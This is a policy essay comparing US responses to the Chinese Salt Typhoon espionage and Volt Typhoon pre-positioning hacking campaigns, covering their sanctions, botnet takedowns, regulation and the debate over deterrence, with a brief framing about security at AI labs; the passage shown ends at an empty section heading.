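# Espionage and preparation for sabotage: US responses to Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, and what they suggest for AI labs

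## What Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon were

Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two Chinese hacking groups and their campaigns against the United States and its allies. Microsoft puts "Typhoon" in the name of every group it traces to China. Other security companies call Volt Typhoon Vanguard Panda or Bronze Silhouette. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies to learn who was talking to whom, and in some cases what they said. Volt Typhoon broke into the networks of water, power, transport and communications organizations, collected passwords, and kept its access. US agencies regard Salt Typhoon as spying and Volt Typhoon as preparation to disrupt American infrastructure in a war.

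The US government responded differently to the two campaigns, and specialists disagree about whether they deserve different treatment. An intruder at an AI company might copy a model and leave, or might keep hidden access to the data center that runs it, and governments would similarly have to decide whether those are the same kind of offense.

### Spying, pre-positioning and sabotage

Espionage means secretly obtaining information, and the system that held it keeps working as before. Sabotage means disrupting, degrading or destroying a system. The usual examples of sabotage are Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid and Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's nuclear program.

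Pre-positioning means gaining access to a system in peacetime and keeping it, so as to be able to disrupt the system later. American officials call this "cyber operational preparation of the environment", which The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, explains as placing capabilities in key digital systems ahead of a possible conflict. It is not yet sabotage, because the intruder hasn't disrupted anything and may never do so.

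Organizations that run physical equipment tend to have two kinds of computers. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, files and staff accounts. Operational technology (OT) controls equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling. The two are often connected, so an intruder who wants to stop a pump can start from an employee's office account.

Once inside a network, an intruder who is "living off the land" uses the network's own administrative tools and a stolen but valid password instead of installing malicious software, which security products look for. In the logs, this activity looks much like an employee's work.

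### Salt Typhoon

The FBI began investigating Salt Typhoon in the late spring of 2024, according to a senior official at a press briefing covered by Cybersecurity Dive. Newspapers broke the story that August. On October 25 the FBI and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American organizations defend their networks) confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had entered commercial telecommunications systems.

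The FBI dates the Salt Typhoon intrusions to at least 2019, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) gives the same year. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) gives a later date, 2021. Agencies from twelve other countries co-signed this technical advisory with the NSA (National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying service) and its U.S. partners. The two dates need not conflict, because the agencies say the activity they track only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon.

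By December 27, 2024, the White House counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims, Fortune (2024) reported. The ninth was identified only after the government sent companies instructions on how to hunt for the intruders. The victims included AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile mostly escaped. After months of looking for odd activity, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system.

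The intruders mainly targeted routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, including the large backbone routers of the major carriers. The agencies saw them exploit publicly known flaws and, as of August 2025, had not seen them use any flaw unknown to the manufacturer. According to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025), some of the flaws dated back to 2018, and many telecom companies had never installed the patches. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had received a warning four years earlier about a "perilous" state of affairs in the national networks.

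Once on a router, the hackers changed its access rules to let themselves back in, opened extra ports, and in some cases set it to copy passing traffic. They made these changes for access and intelligence collection.

Salt Typhoon mostly took call records. A phone company's record of a call or text shows who contacted whom, when, and often from where, but not what was said or written. An FBI official said at a 2024 briefing that the bulk theft mostly affected people in the Washington area. Fortune (2025), citing the FBI, reported that the hackers intercepted more than a million records from carriers including AT&T, Lumen and Verizon. According to other accounts, the records came from over a million users, which would mean far more records, since one phone can produce dozens in a week.

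The hackers also sought the content of calls and texts from a much smaller group. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA described this group as "a limited number of individuals", mostly people in government or politics. Fortune later put the number at more than 100 Americans. Donald Trump and JD Vance were among them. Defense One reported that the campaign targeted their phone conversations, but this does not establish how much anyone in China heard.

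Salt Typhoon also got into the lawful-intercept systems at several carriers, which are the equipment and databases that handle wiretap requests. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American phone companies to build their networks so that investigators can tap a line when a court allows it. For a foreign intelligence service, the list of requests may be more useful than the recordings, because it shows whom the FBI is watching. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, told the Washington Post, in an interview carried by the Daily Herald, that the hackers could map who was calling whom and whom the United States suspected of spying. In a public appeal for tips, the FBI (2025) wrote that the hackers had copied "select information" subject to court-ordered requests, which is a narrower claim than that they took the whole list.

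The FBI's August 2025 figure of about 600 companies counts organizations that the bureau notified because, as Leatherman explained, Salt Typhoon had an interest in their systems. A notification does not confirm a break-in, so the hackers may have entered fewer. The targets were in some 80 countries. Besides phone companies, the August 2025 advisory lists government, transportation, lodging and military infrastructure networks. According to the advisory, hotel and travel data, together with phone data, can let Chinese intelligence follow a person's movements around the world.

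One Salt Typhoon episode fits less neatly into the distinction between espionage and preparation for sabotage. According to a Department of Homeland Security memo that Defense One described, between January and March 2024 the group took configuration files belonging to US government and critical infrastructure bodies, including at least two state agencies, and compromised the systems of one state's National Guard. Configuration files record how a network is set up, which would help a saboteur as well as a spy.

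According to a bipartisan House report from August 2026, three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States, even though American authorities had tried to push them out of US networks (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). The House investigators tied this presence to Salt Typhoon. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers, though this does not by itself show that the carrier knew its network was being used this way.

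### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) publicly disclosed Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023. Its intrusions on Guam and the US mainland began in mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific with large air and naval bases, and US forces would rely on it in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

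Nine months later, on February 7, 2024 (NSA, 2024), CISA, the NSA, the FBI and their Five Eyes partners went further in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The American agencies' central assessment, held with high confidence, was that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself on IT networks so that it could move from there to operational technology (OT) and disrupt what the OT controls during a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

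The agencies had confirmed break-ins at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. Some victims were small organizations with weak security that mattered because of the larger organizations or the places they served. In some networks, the agencies found signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years. That would mean they got in by early 2019, well before the mid-2021 start given in most accounts. Canada's cyber agency judged that the direct threat was probably lower to Canadian infrastructure than to American infrastructure, but noted that an American outage would likely affect Canada too.

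In a typical intrusion, according to the agencies, the hackers first studied the organization from outside, including its key IT staff and their habits. They got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall or router, and looked for an administrator's password. They used it to reach the domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to what, and copied its database of accounts. The passwords in that database are scrambled, so the hackers took the copy away and probably cracked them offline. They could then move through the network as legitimate users. They rarely installed malware, relying instead on tools already on the system, and they deleted selected logs.

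Then they did very little except return occasionally to steal a fresh copy of the passwords. In one case they probably took the password database from three domain controllers over four years.

The agencies saw the hackers try vendors' default passwords on operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment, and in some cases the stolen accounts would have let them in. Such access could let an intruder tamper with server room cooling or interfere with energy and water controls. In one confirmed compromise, the hackers had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

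Nobody has publicly reported that Volt Typhoon used its access to disrupt anything. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham, cited in the encyclopedia article *Cyberwarfare and China*, notes that as of mid-2024 there had been no public report of any Chinese cyberattack on the scale of Stuxnet or the attacks on Ukraine's grid. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China keeps dormant access to critical systems to gain leverage in peacetime as well as to cause havoc in a conflict.

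Volt Typhoon's campaign continued after it was exposed. The group used to hide its traffic behind the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices that The Washington Times (2026) describes as mostly Cisco and Netgear routers. After the FBI disrupted that botnet, the group relied more on another network, which researchers at the telecom company Lumen's Black Lotus Labs call Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes it as a chain of compromised devices that the hackers can rebuild from different parts in under two minutes.

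Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims since it first spotted the activity. They include water, energy, rail, aviation, maritime and emergency services organizations, telecom providers, defense contractors and universities. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned against treating the list as complete. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the hackers also affected Energy Department facilities. Kapko's account describes the victims Black Lotus Labs notified but mentions no outage.

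### Who ran them

In the usual shorthand, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, ran Salt Typhoon, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military, ran Volt Typhoon. The public evidence is stronger for Salt Typhoon, but even that evidence links the ministry to the campaign indirectly, through contractors.

When the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology in January 2025, it accused the company of "direct involvement" in Salt Typhoon and said the ministry had strong ties to it. The August 2025 advisory names two more companies, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. The agencies list units of both the ministry and the PLA among the companies' customers, which complicates the shorthand. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025), in its annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, attributes the campaign simply to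 "a Chinese cybersecurity firm".

Volt Typhoon's link to the Chinese state is much better supported than its link to the PLA. American agencies firmly attribute the group to China but say little about which organization runs it. The February 2024 advisory attributes it only to the Chinese state. The Pentagon discusses the group under the heading of PLA cyber developments, but calls its operations "China sponsored". Outside analysts commonly name the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which is a plausible inference because many of the targets bear on moving American troops. The Strategist's *Recent Chinese cyber intrusions signal a strategic shift* raises the alternative that the Ministry of State Security or a team of contractors did the work, gathering intelligence for a future battlefield.

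### What China says

Beijing denies both campaigns. In April 2024, Chinese officials said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang with no state backing. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has also called the Volt Typhoon story a disinformation campaign by American intelligence. An October 2024 Chinese report published by China Daily (2024) accuses US agencies of using a toolkit codenamed Marble to disguise their own attacks and blame them on other countries.

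The two claims are compatible if the gang was real and the American label was false. But the gang explanation is hard to believe, because ransomware gangs make money by locking up files and demanding payment, while the intruders the American agencies describe sat in networks for years doing almost nothing.

Chinese officials reportedly came close to admitting responsibility for Volt Typhoon at a secret meeting in December 2024. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, they linked the intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to US support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took this as a tacit acknowledgment. But the account relies on unnamed sources, the remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, and Beijing has not repeated them in public.

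The Chinese state-run Global Times disputed the evidence on Salt Typhoon in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026). The article cites Chinese experts who said that the congressional claims about Chinese carriers lacked a factual basis and reflected a misunderstanding of how global communications work.

### Timeline

- **Mid-2021:** Volt Typhoon's intrusions begin, in the usual dating.
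- **May 24, 2023:** Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments disclose Volt Typhoon.
- **December 2023:** The FBI disrupts the KV Botnet.
- **February 7, 2024:** The United States and its allies publish the main Volt Typhoon advisory.
- **Late spring 2024:** The FBI begins investigating Salt Typhoon.
- **October 25, 2024:** The FBI and CISA confirm the telecom intrusions.
- **December 2024:** American and Chinese officials discuss the infrastructure intrusions in private; the White House announces a ninth telecom victim of Salt Typhoon.
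- **January 17, 2025:** The Treasury sanctions Sichuan Juxinhe.
- **August 27, 2025:** Agencies from thirteen countries publish the advisory on activity overlapping Salt Typhoon.
- **April 2026:** Ten countries issue a joint report on Chinese covert networks.
- **August 2026:** The House report on Chinese carriers appears.
- **October 28, 2026:** Black Lotus Labs publishes its findings on Silent Train.

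## What the United States did about each campaign

American officials publicly blamed China for both campaigns but responded differently to each. For Volt Typhoon, the FBI removed malware from hijacked routers that the hackers had used as relays, and the White House complained to Beijing. For Salt Typhoon, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, and the FBI asked for tips, noting that a reward was available. Regulators also ruled that phone companies must secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling ten months later. No public US sanction or indictment so far appears to name Volt Typhoon.

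| Measure | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| Public attribution | Advisories in May 2023 and February 2024 blame the Chinese state, without naming a company or person | FBI and CISA blame China in October 2024; US agencies name three companies during 2025 |
| Technical takedown | FBI removes KV Botnet malware from routers, starting in December 2023 | None made public |
| Sanctions | None made public | Sichuan Juxinhe, January 17, 2025 |
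| Indictments | None made public | None made public |
| Rewards | No appeal specific to the campaign | FBI appeal in April 2025, backed by a standing offer of up to $10 million |
| Regulation | Warnings to states and utilities, but no comparable federal rule | FCC security ruling in January 2025, which the FCC rescinded that November |
| Diplomacy | Complaints to Chinese leaders and officials in 2024 | Unclear whether the same complaints covered it |
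| Ended or shelved | Nothing known | Cyber Safety Review Board inquiry (January 2025); reported plan to sanction the Ministry of State Security (December 2025) |

### Volt Typhoon

The agencies wrote the 2023 and 2024 advisories mainly for the people who run American networks, and described the hackers' methods in enough detail for a water utility or a port to search its own logs for signs of them. By publishing the second advisory, the agencies also let Beijing know that they had found the hackers' access and what they thought it was for.

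The Justice Department announced the operation against the KV Botnet on January 31, 2024, a week before the second advisory. That day Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told a House committee that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves to "wreak havoc" on American infrastructure.

The hijacked routers and firewalls were in homes and small offices, so the hackers' traffic seemed to come from ordinary addresses instead of from China. A judge signed the first warrant on December 6, 2023, and the FBI then sent the infected devices commands that deleted the malware and cut their links to the botnet. The malware was stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device would also have removed it, but the hackers could then have reinfected the device.

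The operators noticed and fought back, according to Lumen's *KV-botnet*. They worked for eight hours straight on December 8 and for nearly ten on December 9. Over four days they contacted 3,045 devices, including 2,158 firewalls from one Netgear line, about a third of that line's firewalls then on the internet. Lumen blocked traffic to the operators' control servers, and by the end of January it judged the main part of the botnet defunct, though the group later found other relays.

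The FBI could do this because of a change to the rules of criminal procedure. A federal search warrant ordinarily covers property in the judge's own district. *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon* (Simmons, 2025) explains that since 2016 a judge has been able to authorize remote access to damaged computers spread over five or more districts. The FBI was therefore working on American-owned routers under a US court order. The hackers lost a tool and days of work, but none of them was identified or charged through the operation.

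The operation against the KV Botnet was aimed at more than pre-positioning. Several Chinese state groups, including Volt Typhoon, used the botnet, and Lumen described its use as espionage and intelligence activity against critical infrastructure. The Justice Department presented the operation as a blow to the hackers behind Volt Typhoon, but taking down a shared relay network also hinders espionage.

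The complaints to Beijing are harder to document, since most exchanges between the governments were private. In Lima on November 16, 2024, President Biden told Xi Jinping he was deeply concerned about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure, according to the White House account of the meeting. This wording fits Volt Typhoon best, but it could also cover Salt Typhoon, which had become public a few weeks earlier, since phone networks count as critical infrastructure too. American officials raised the infrastructure intrusions again at the secret meeting that December.

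At home, the government mostly asked utilities to protect themselves. In March 2024 the White House and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water, wrote to state governors, naming Volt Typhoon as a threat to water systems and urging them to check the systems' defenses. The letter did not place any legal duty on utilities.

In March 2025, when the Treasury Department listed its recent sanctions over Chinese hacking, it cited Salt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, a third Chinese group, but not Volt Typhoon. The sanctions since March 2024 listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Chinese Hackers for Treasury, Telecom Breaches* include several companies and their employees, none of them linked to Volt Typhoon. The Treasury had the legal power to impose sanctions over Volt Typhoon. Just before leaving office, Biden signed an order that widened its authority to sanction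 people for hacking critical infrastructure, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Salt Typhoon

The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe, a hacking contractor in Sichuan, on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration. The sanctions freeze the company's U.S. assets, though it may have few, and bar Americans from doing business with it.

The same announcement covered Yin Kecheng, a hacker based in Shanghai. Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that Yin was accused of a break-in at the Treasury itself, separate from Salt Typhoon. In March 2025 the Justice Department unsealed indictments of Yin and of Zhou Shuai, whom the Treasury calls a hacker and data broker, and the State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of either. They were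 among 12 Chinese nationals charged in a joint announcement, along with two officers of China's national police ministry and employees of i-Soon, a hacking contractor. None of the charges was for the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

No one has been indicted over Salt Typhoon, possibly because investigators still need to identify the people behind it or find better evidence against them. When the FBI appealed to the public on April 24, 2025, three months after the Treasury had named a company, it asked especially for information about specific individuals behind the campaign. The reward of up to $10 million comes from Rewards for Justice, a State Department program with a standing offer for information on anyone who hacks American critical infrastructure for a foreign government, so an informant on Volt Typhoon could claim it too.

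The Treasury did not sanction the two other companies that NSA, CISA, FBI and partners named in August 2025. In October, Simmons was still urging it to do so.

The FBI has also not announced a takedown of Salt Typhoon infrastructure comparable to the KV Botnet operation. The August advisory suggests a reason. The agencies had seen the hackers use rented servers and compromised routers, but not a publicly known botnet, so there was no single network of infected home devices for the FBI to clean.

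The main regulatory response came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees phone companies. In January 2025, under its outgoing Democratic leadership, the FCC ruled that the 1994 wiretap law already obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed requiring carriers to write a security plan and certify each year that they had one. This was a large step for an industry with few such binding duties. The FCC had finalized incident-reporting rules for telecom companies only in March 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

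Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who became chairman that month, had opposed the ruling. On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted two to one to rescind it and withdraw the proposed rule. The majority argued that the ruling misread the 1994 law and that the carriers had meanwhile agreed to improve their security voluntarily. Anna Gomez, who dissented, objected that nobody could enforce voluntary promises. Carr preferred to act against Chinese equipment and companies. As Simmons describes, Carr set up a Council on National Security, which helps investigate companies on the FCC's list of products too risky to sell in the United States, and the FCC moved to ban equipment-testing laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries.

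A second inquiry into the phone companies' failures had ended by then. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks, had published a harsh account in 2024 of how Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's email systems. It was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, in the first days of Trump's second term. The board never published findings on Salt Typhoon, so there is no official public account of how the hackers got into so many carriers or why the carriers took so long to notice.

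The government apparently prepared its largest measure, sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security itself over Salt Typhoon, and then shelved it. In early December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted the plans to avoid endangering a trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached in South Korea on October 30. Under the truce, the United States agreed not to impose 100 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and China agreed to hold off on export licensing for rare earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need. The Financial Times also reported that the administration would not enact major new export controls on China. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A few days later, Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* quoted a US official who did not dispute the pause and spoke of "mutually beneficial trade relations".

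Sanctions on the ministry would have gone well beyond those on Juxinhe. They would have penalized the intelligence service that US officials consider the customer, and any foreign bank or company that dealt with it would have risked its American business.

The FBI's appeal and the thirteen-country advisory both appeared under Trump, so Axios went too far when it wrote that his administration had not responded publicly to Salt Typhoon. But neither measure penalized anyone.

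### The operations and the House report of 2026

In August and October 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced two more operations against Chinese hackers, neither of which concerned Salt Typhoon or Volt Typhoon.

On August 26 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. A group calling itself QTFY built and ran them, and its members worked for a company in Nanjing. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could break into some of them automatically. On one day in 2024 it processed more than two million tasks. QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through infected devices and commercial relay services to hide its origin. The programmers had written the domain names into both platforms, so both stopped working once the government held the domains (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese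 hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*).

QTFY's closest link to either campaign is a shared customer. The Nanjing company did business with a unit of the Ministry of State Security that had also dealt with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, one of the three Salt Typhoon companies, according to the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). That does not make QTFY part of Salt Typhoon. Cybersecurity Dive reported that QTFY also employed former PLA members and that its paying customers included both the PLA and the ministry.

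In describing QTFY, the Justice Department stressed attacks on critical infrastructure, while Lumen's *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) called the company a "quartermaster" that supplied Chinese spies with relays and target lists. The two descriptions are compatible because the department was describing the victims and Lumen was describing what the hackers did to them. The victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, power companies and hospitals. In May 2024 the hackers took data from more than 300 organizations. Damon Rouse of Black Lotus Labs told Cybersecurity Dive that it was "a classic espionage campaign" and that the researchers had seen no destructive components.

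Some evidence points the other way. In 2021 QTFY installed remote-access malware on systems in Taiwan's energy sector, and in February 2026 it targeted an American water district. Two of the Nanjing company's business partners specialize in the security of industrial control systems. Rouse's point about destructive components does not settle the matter, because the agencies rarely saw malware of any kind from Volt Typhoon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Group QTFY Uses Custom-Built Platforms to Target US Infrastructure* noted that the official advisory did not disclose the hackers' aims, but considered espionage a likely motive. On the public evidence, QTFY looks mostly like a supplier of spying tools, though some of its customers may have wanted to do more than gather information.

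On October 8 the Justice Department and the FBI announced the seizure of two tools belonging to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security company that the FBI believes is Flax Typhoon. The hackers had used one of the tools, Microscan, against an American power company, Japanese and Polish airports, and Taiwanese universities, according to *The FBI has seized tools used by Chinese hackers for cyber operations* (Riddle and Tucker, 2026). Descriptions of the hacking were again mixed. Officials emphasized critical infrastructure, while *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and partners, 2026) described hackers who stole emails and passwords.

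The August 2026 House report on Chinese carriers concerned Salt Typhoon, but it was an investigation and imposed no measures. American regulators had denied or revoked the licenses of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom between 2019 and 2022, before Salt Typhoon became public. Those orders never required the companies to remove equipment, leave data centers or cut private network links. Constantin explained that the FCC can ban a carrier's services but not its hardware, leases or private connections.

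China Mobile International was the carrier whose network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. The committee counted at least 192 such appearances in routing data from the days when the campaign became public, but called this evidence "not definitive". The report's evidence that the earlier orders had a gap is stronger than its evidence that the carriers helped the hackers.

### Whether Washington tolerated the spying

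People often say that Washington tolerated the spying but not the pre-positioning, and American officials' statements partly support this. In 2015, after Chinese hackers took the personnel records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". The Obama administration did not retaliate with cyber operations. Nobody in office has talked about Volt Typhoon that way, and Wray and other officials described it as preparation to hurt civilians.

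But US officials also spoke harshly about Salt Typhoon. Simmons recalls that Wray called it the most significant cyber espionage campaign in history. Senators from both parties urged offensive operations against China in response.

The formal penalties do not fit the summary. The Treasury sanctioned a company for the spying campaign but has not publicly sanctioned anyone for the pre-positioning campaign. The difference is only one company, which the sanctions probably harmed little, so it doesn't show that the government punished spying more severely. The government could also have retaliated secretly for either campaign.

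A better explanation is that the government used whatever tools each case allowed, disrupting botnets it had found and sanctioning companies it could name. Volt Typhoon used a botnet, which the FBI took down, but American officials have never publicly connected the group to a company. For Salt Typhoon, they could name companies but knew of no botnet. Flax Typhoon, which the agencies say mainly steals data, had both. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes the September 2024 disruption of its botnet of more than 200,000 devices, and in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned the company, Integrity Technology Group. Three cases are a small sample, but all of them fit this explanation, and the hackers' purpose does not seem to have decided the response in any of them.

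The Treasury has also sanctioned hackers who broke into critical infrastructure when it could identify them. In March 2024 it sanctioned Wuhan Xiaoruizhi Science and Technology Company and seven people, whom it accused of helping to hack American critical infrastructure organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the PLA ran Volt Typhoon, that alone would not protect its operators from criminal charges. The Justice Department charged five PLA officers in 2014 with stealing trade secrets, and four more in 2020 over the theft of some 145 million Americans' data from the credit bureau Equifax. The agencies may not know who the Volt Typhoon operators are, or they may know and prefer not to reveal how they found out.

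But two months after the agencies named the other two Salt Typhoon companies, the Treasury had not sanctioned them. Trade explains this better than a lack of names does. American and Chinese negotiators were working toward the October truce, and the reported decision not to sanction the Ministry of State Security came soon after it. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Axios that earlier administrations had also commonly held back on China during economic negotiations.

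Trade explains less about the US response to Volt Typhoon. The group had been publicly known for more than two years before the truce, and the Biden administration did not sanction anyone for it in that time. Trade also hasn't stopped every kind of action. The two seizures of 2026 came within a year of the truce, and both hit Chinese companies that worked for the Ministry of State Security. The Trump administration may find a seizure easier to reconcile with a trade deal than sanctions on a ministry, because the FBI can present it as ordinary police work against criminal tools.

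The change of president matters most for the measures that ended. Biden's officials made the FCC ruling and imposed the Juxinhe sanctions in their last days in office, so a successor who disliked the ruling could reverse it. But the reasons for the reversals had little to do with espionage. Carr's majority objected to the FCC's reading of a wiretap law and to binding rules on American phone companies. The Department of Homeland Security closed the review board along with all its other advisory committees. Of the dropped measures, only the reported halt to sanctions on the ministry was a decision to go easier on China over Salt Typhoon, and the officials who described it to the Financial Times gave trade as the reason.

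## The view that the two campaigns call for different responses

The hackers' purpose had little visible effect on how Washington responded to the two campaigns, but some specialists think it should have determined the response. In their view, Salt Typhoon was spying, and threats can't stop spying, so the United States should concentrate on counterintelligence and securing its networks. Volt Typhoon gave China the means to do damage it hasn't yet done, so they think a threat might still prevent that damage.

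Two articles from early 2025 make this case most fully. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* is by Erica Lonergan, who teaches at Columbia University, and Michael Poznansky, who teaches at the U.S. Naval War College. *Typhoons in Cyberspace* is by Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

All three were arguing against the prevailing view in Washington. In December 2024 Mike Waltz, soon to be national security adviser, told CBS that the United States should impose costs on hackers who "steal our data" and, worse, put "cyber time bombs" in water systems, power grids and ports. Lonergan and Poznansky object that officials treat two different problems as one and try to solve both with deterrence, which means stopping someone from acting by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain.

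### Why threats do little against spying

When the United States discovered Salt Typhoon, China already had the call records and was probably using them. Deterrence could therefore apply only to the next campaign, and Lonergan and Poznansky doubt that it would work even then. Spies rely on staying hidden, and information from inside American phone companies is so valuable to China that only an enormous penalty would outweigh it. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that the United States would risk a wider conflict by imposing such a penalty for spying.

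Lonergan and Poznansky are also doubtful because the United States itself spies. Governments grudgingly accept that other governments spy for national security, and Lonergan and Poznansky put Salt Typhoon in the same class as the 2015 theft of federal personnel records. They also compare it with SolarWinds, a Russian operation discovered in 2020, in which hackers got into US government networks through a software company's product. Washington publicly blamed Russia and imposed sanctions, but Lonergan and Poznansky see no clear sign that this deterred either Russia or China from spying.

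Martin is blunter, writing that talk of retaliating for Salt Typhoon "makes absolutely no sense". American intelligence agencies gain a great deal from hacking other governments, so the United States would harm itself by calling it illegitimate. Martin also assumes that the United States already spies extensively on China, which makes "retaliation" a contradiction in terms. He describes Salt Typhoon as China "doing a 'Snowden' to America", after Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

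The point about contradiction holds only for retaliation in kind. The United States can spy on China and still freeze a Chinese contractor's assets, as it did with Sichuan Juxinhe. Martin himself gives an example of threats that reduced one kind of spying. In 2015 the Obama administration threatened sanctions over the theft of American companies' secrets, and Xi Jinping agreed to curb it. Several fairly quiet years followed, with notable exceptions.

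That case weakens the argument less than it seems to. The United States says it doesn't steal secrets to help its own companies, so it could ask China to stop without giving up anything itself. The agreement also suited Xi, who was already bringing China's loosely controlled hackers under central command. With Salt Typhoon, though, Washington would be demanding that China give up something the NSA also does, and the spying serves the Chinese state's own priorities.

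### Defense as the answer to Salt Typhoon

Lonergan and Poznansky would treat Salt Typhoon as a counterintelligence problem. The immediate work is to find out how far the hackers got, remove them and replace vulnerable equipment. In the longer term, the government should try to predict what Chinese intelligence will want next, so likely targets can prepare.

They see a limited role for "defend forward", the American military's practice of disrupting hostile hackers on foreign networks before they strike. They think it might weaken China's ability to run another such campaign, but they don't expect it to change what Beijing wants, and they warn that China could respond in kind. The Strategist's *Defence, not more assertive cyber activity, is the right response* goes further, arguing that Washington should reconsider its whole policy of constantly confronting adversaries online because the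 policy helps normalize large operations.

Martin focuses more on who will pay for better defenses. The hackers exploited old Western-made equipment, yet Congress responded by confirming a $3 billion program to replace Chinese-made equipment. Phone companies have limited commercial reasons to spend heavily on national security, and Martin thinks many won't do enough unless the law requires it. He writes that British phone companies asked their government for binding rules because voluntary spending was hard to sustain in a competitive market. The FCC's January 2025 ruling was a step toward binding rules, but the United States has since abandoned it, even though it was one of the measures most important to this view.

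Senator Mark Warner told reporters that new equipment could cost the phone companies tens of billions of dollars, and that evicting the hackers completely might take 50,000 people and a 12-hour shutdown of the network. He concluded that the United States should threaten to enter Chinese networks in the same way. *Why America Needs Its Own Salt Typhoon* (Uren, 2025) argues that the United States should start spying on those networks without making the threat first. Uren argues that mutual spying would favor the United States because Americans can protect themselves with encrypted messaging apps, while the Chinese government discourages such apps so that it can watch its own population. This policy is aggressive, but it rests on the same premise as Martin's, that states spy on each other and will continue to.

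So far defense hasn't ended the threat from Salt Typhoon. In February 2026 an FBI official, Michael Machtinger, said that threats from the group were "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that two years on, the country still can't say with confidence that the hackers are gone. This is a poor record, but we can't infer much from it about how well compulsory security standards would have worked.

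### Whether the scale of Salt Typhoon matters

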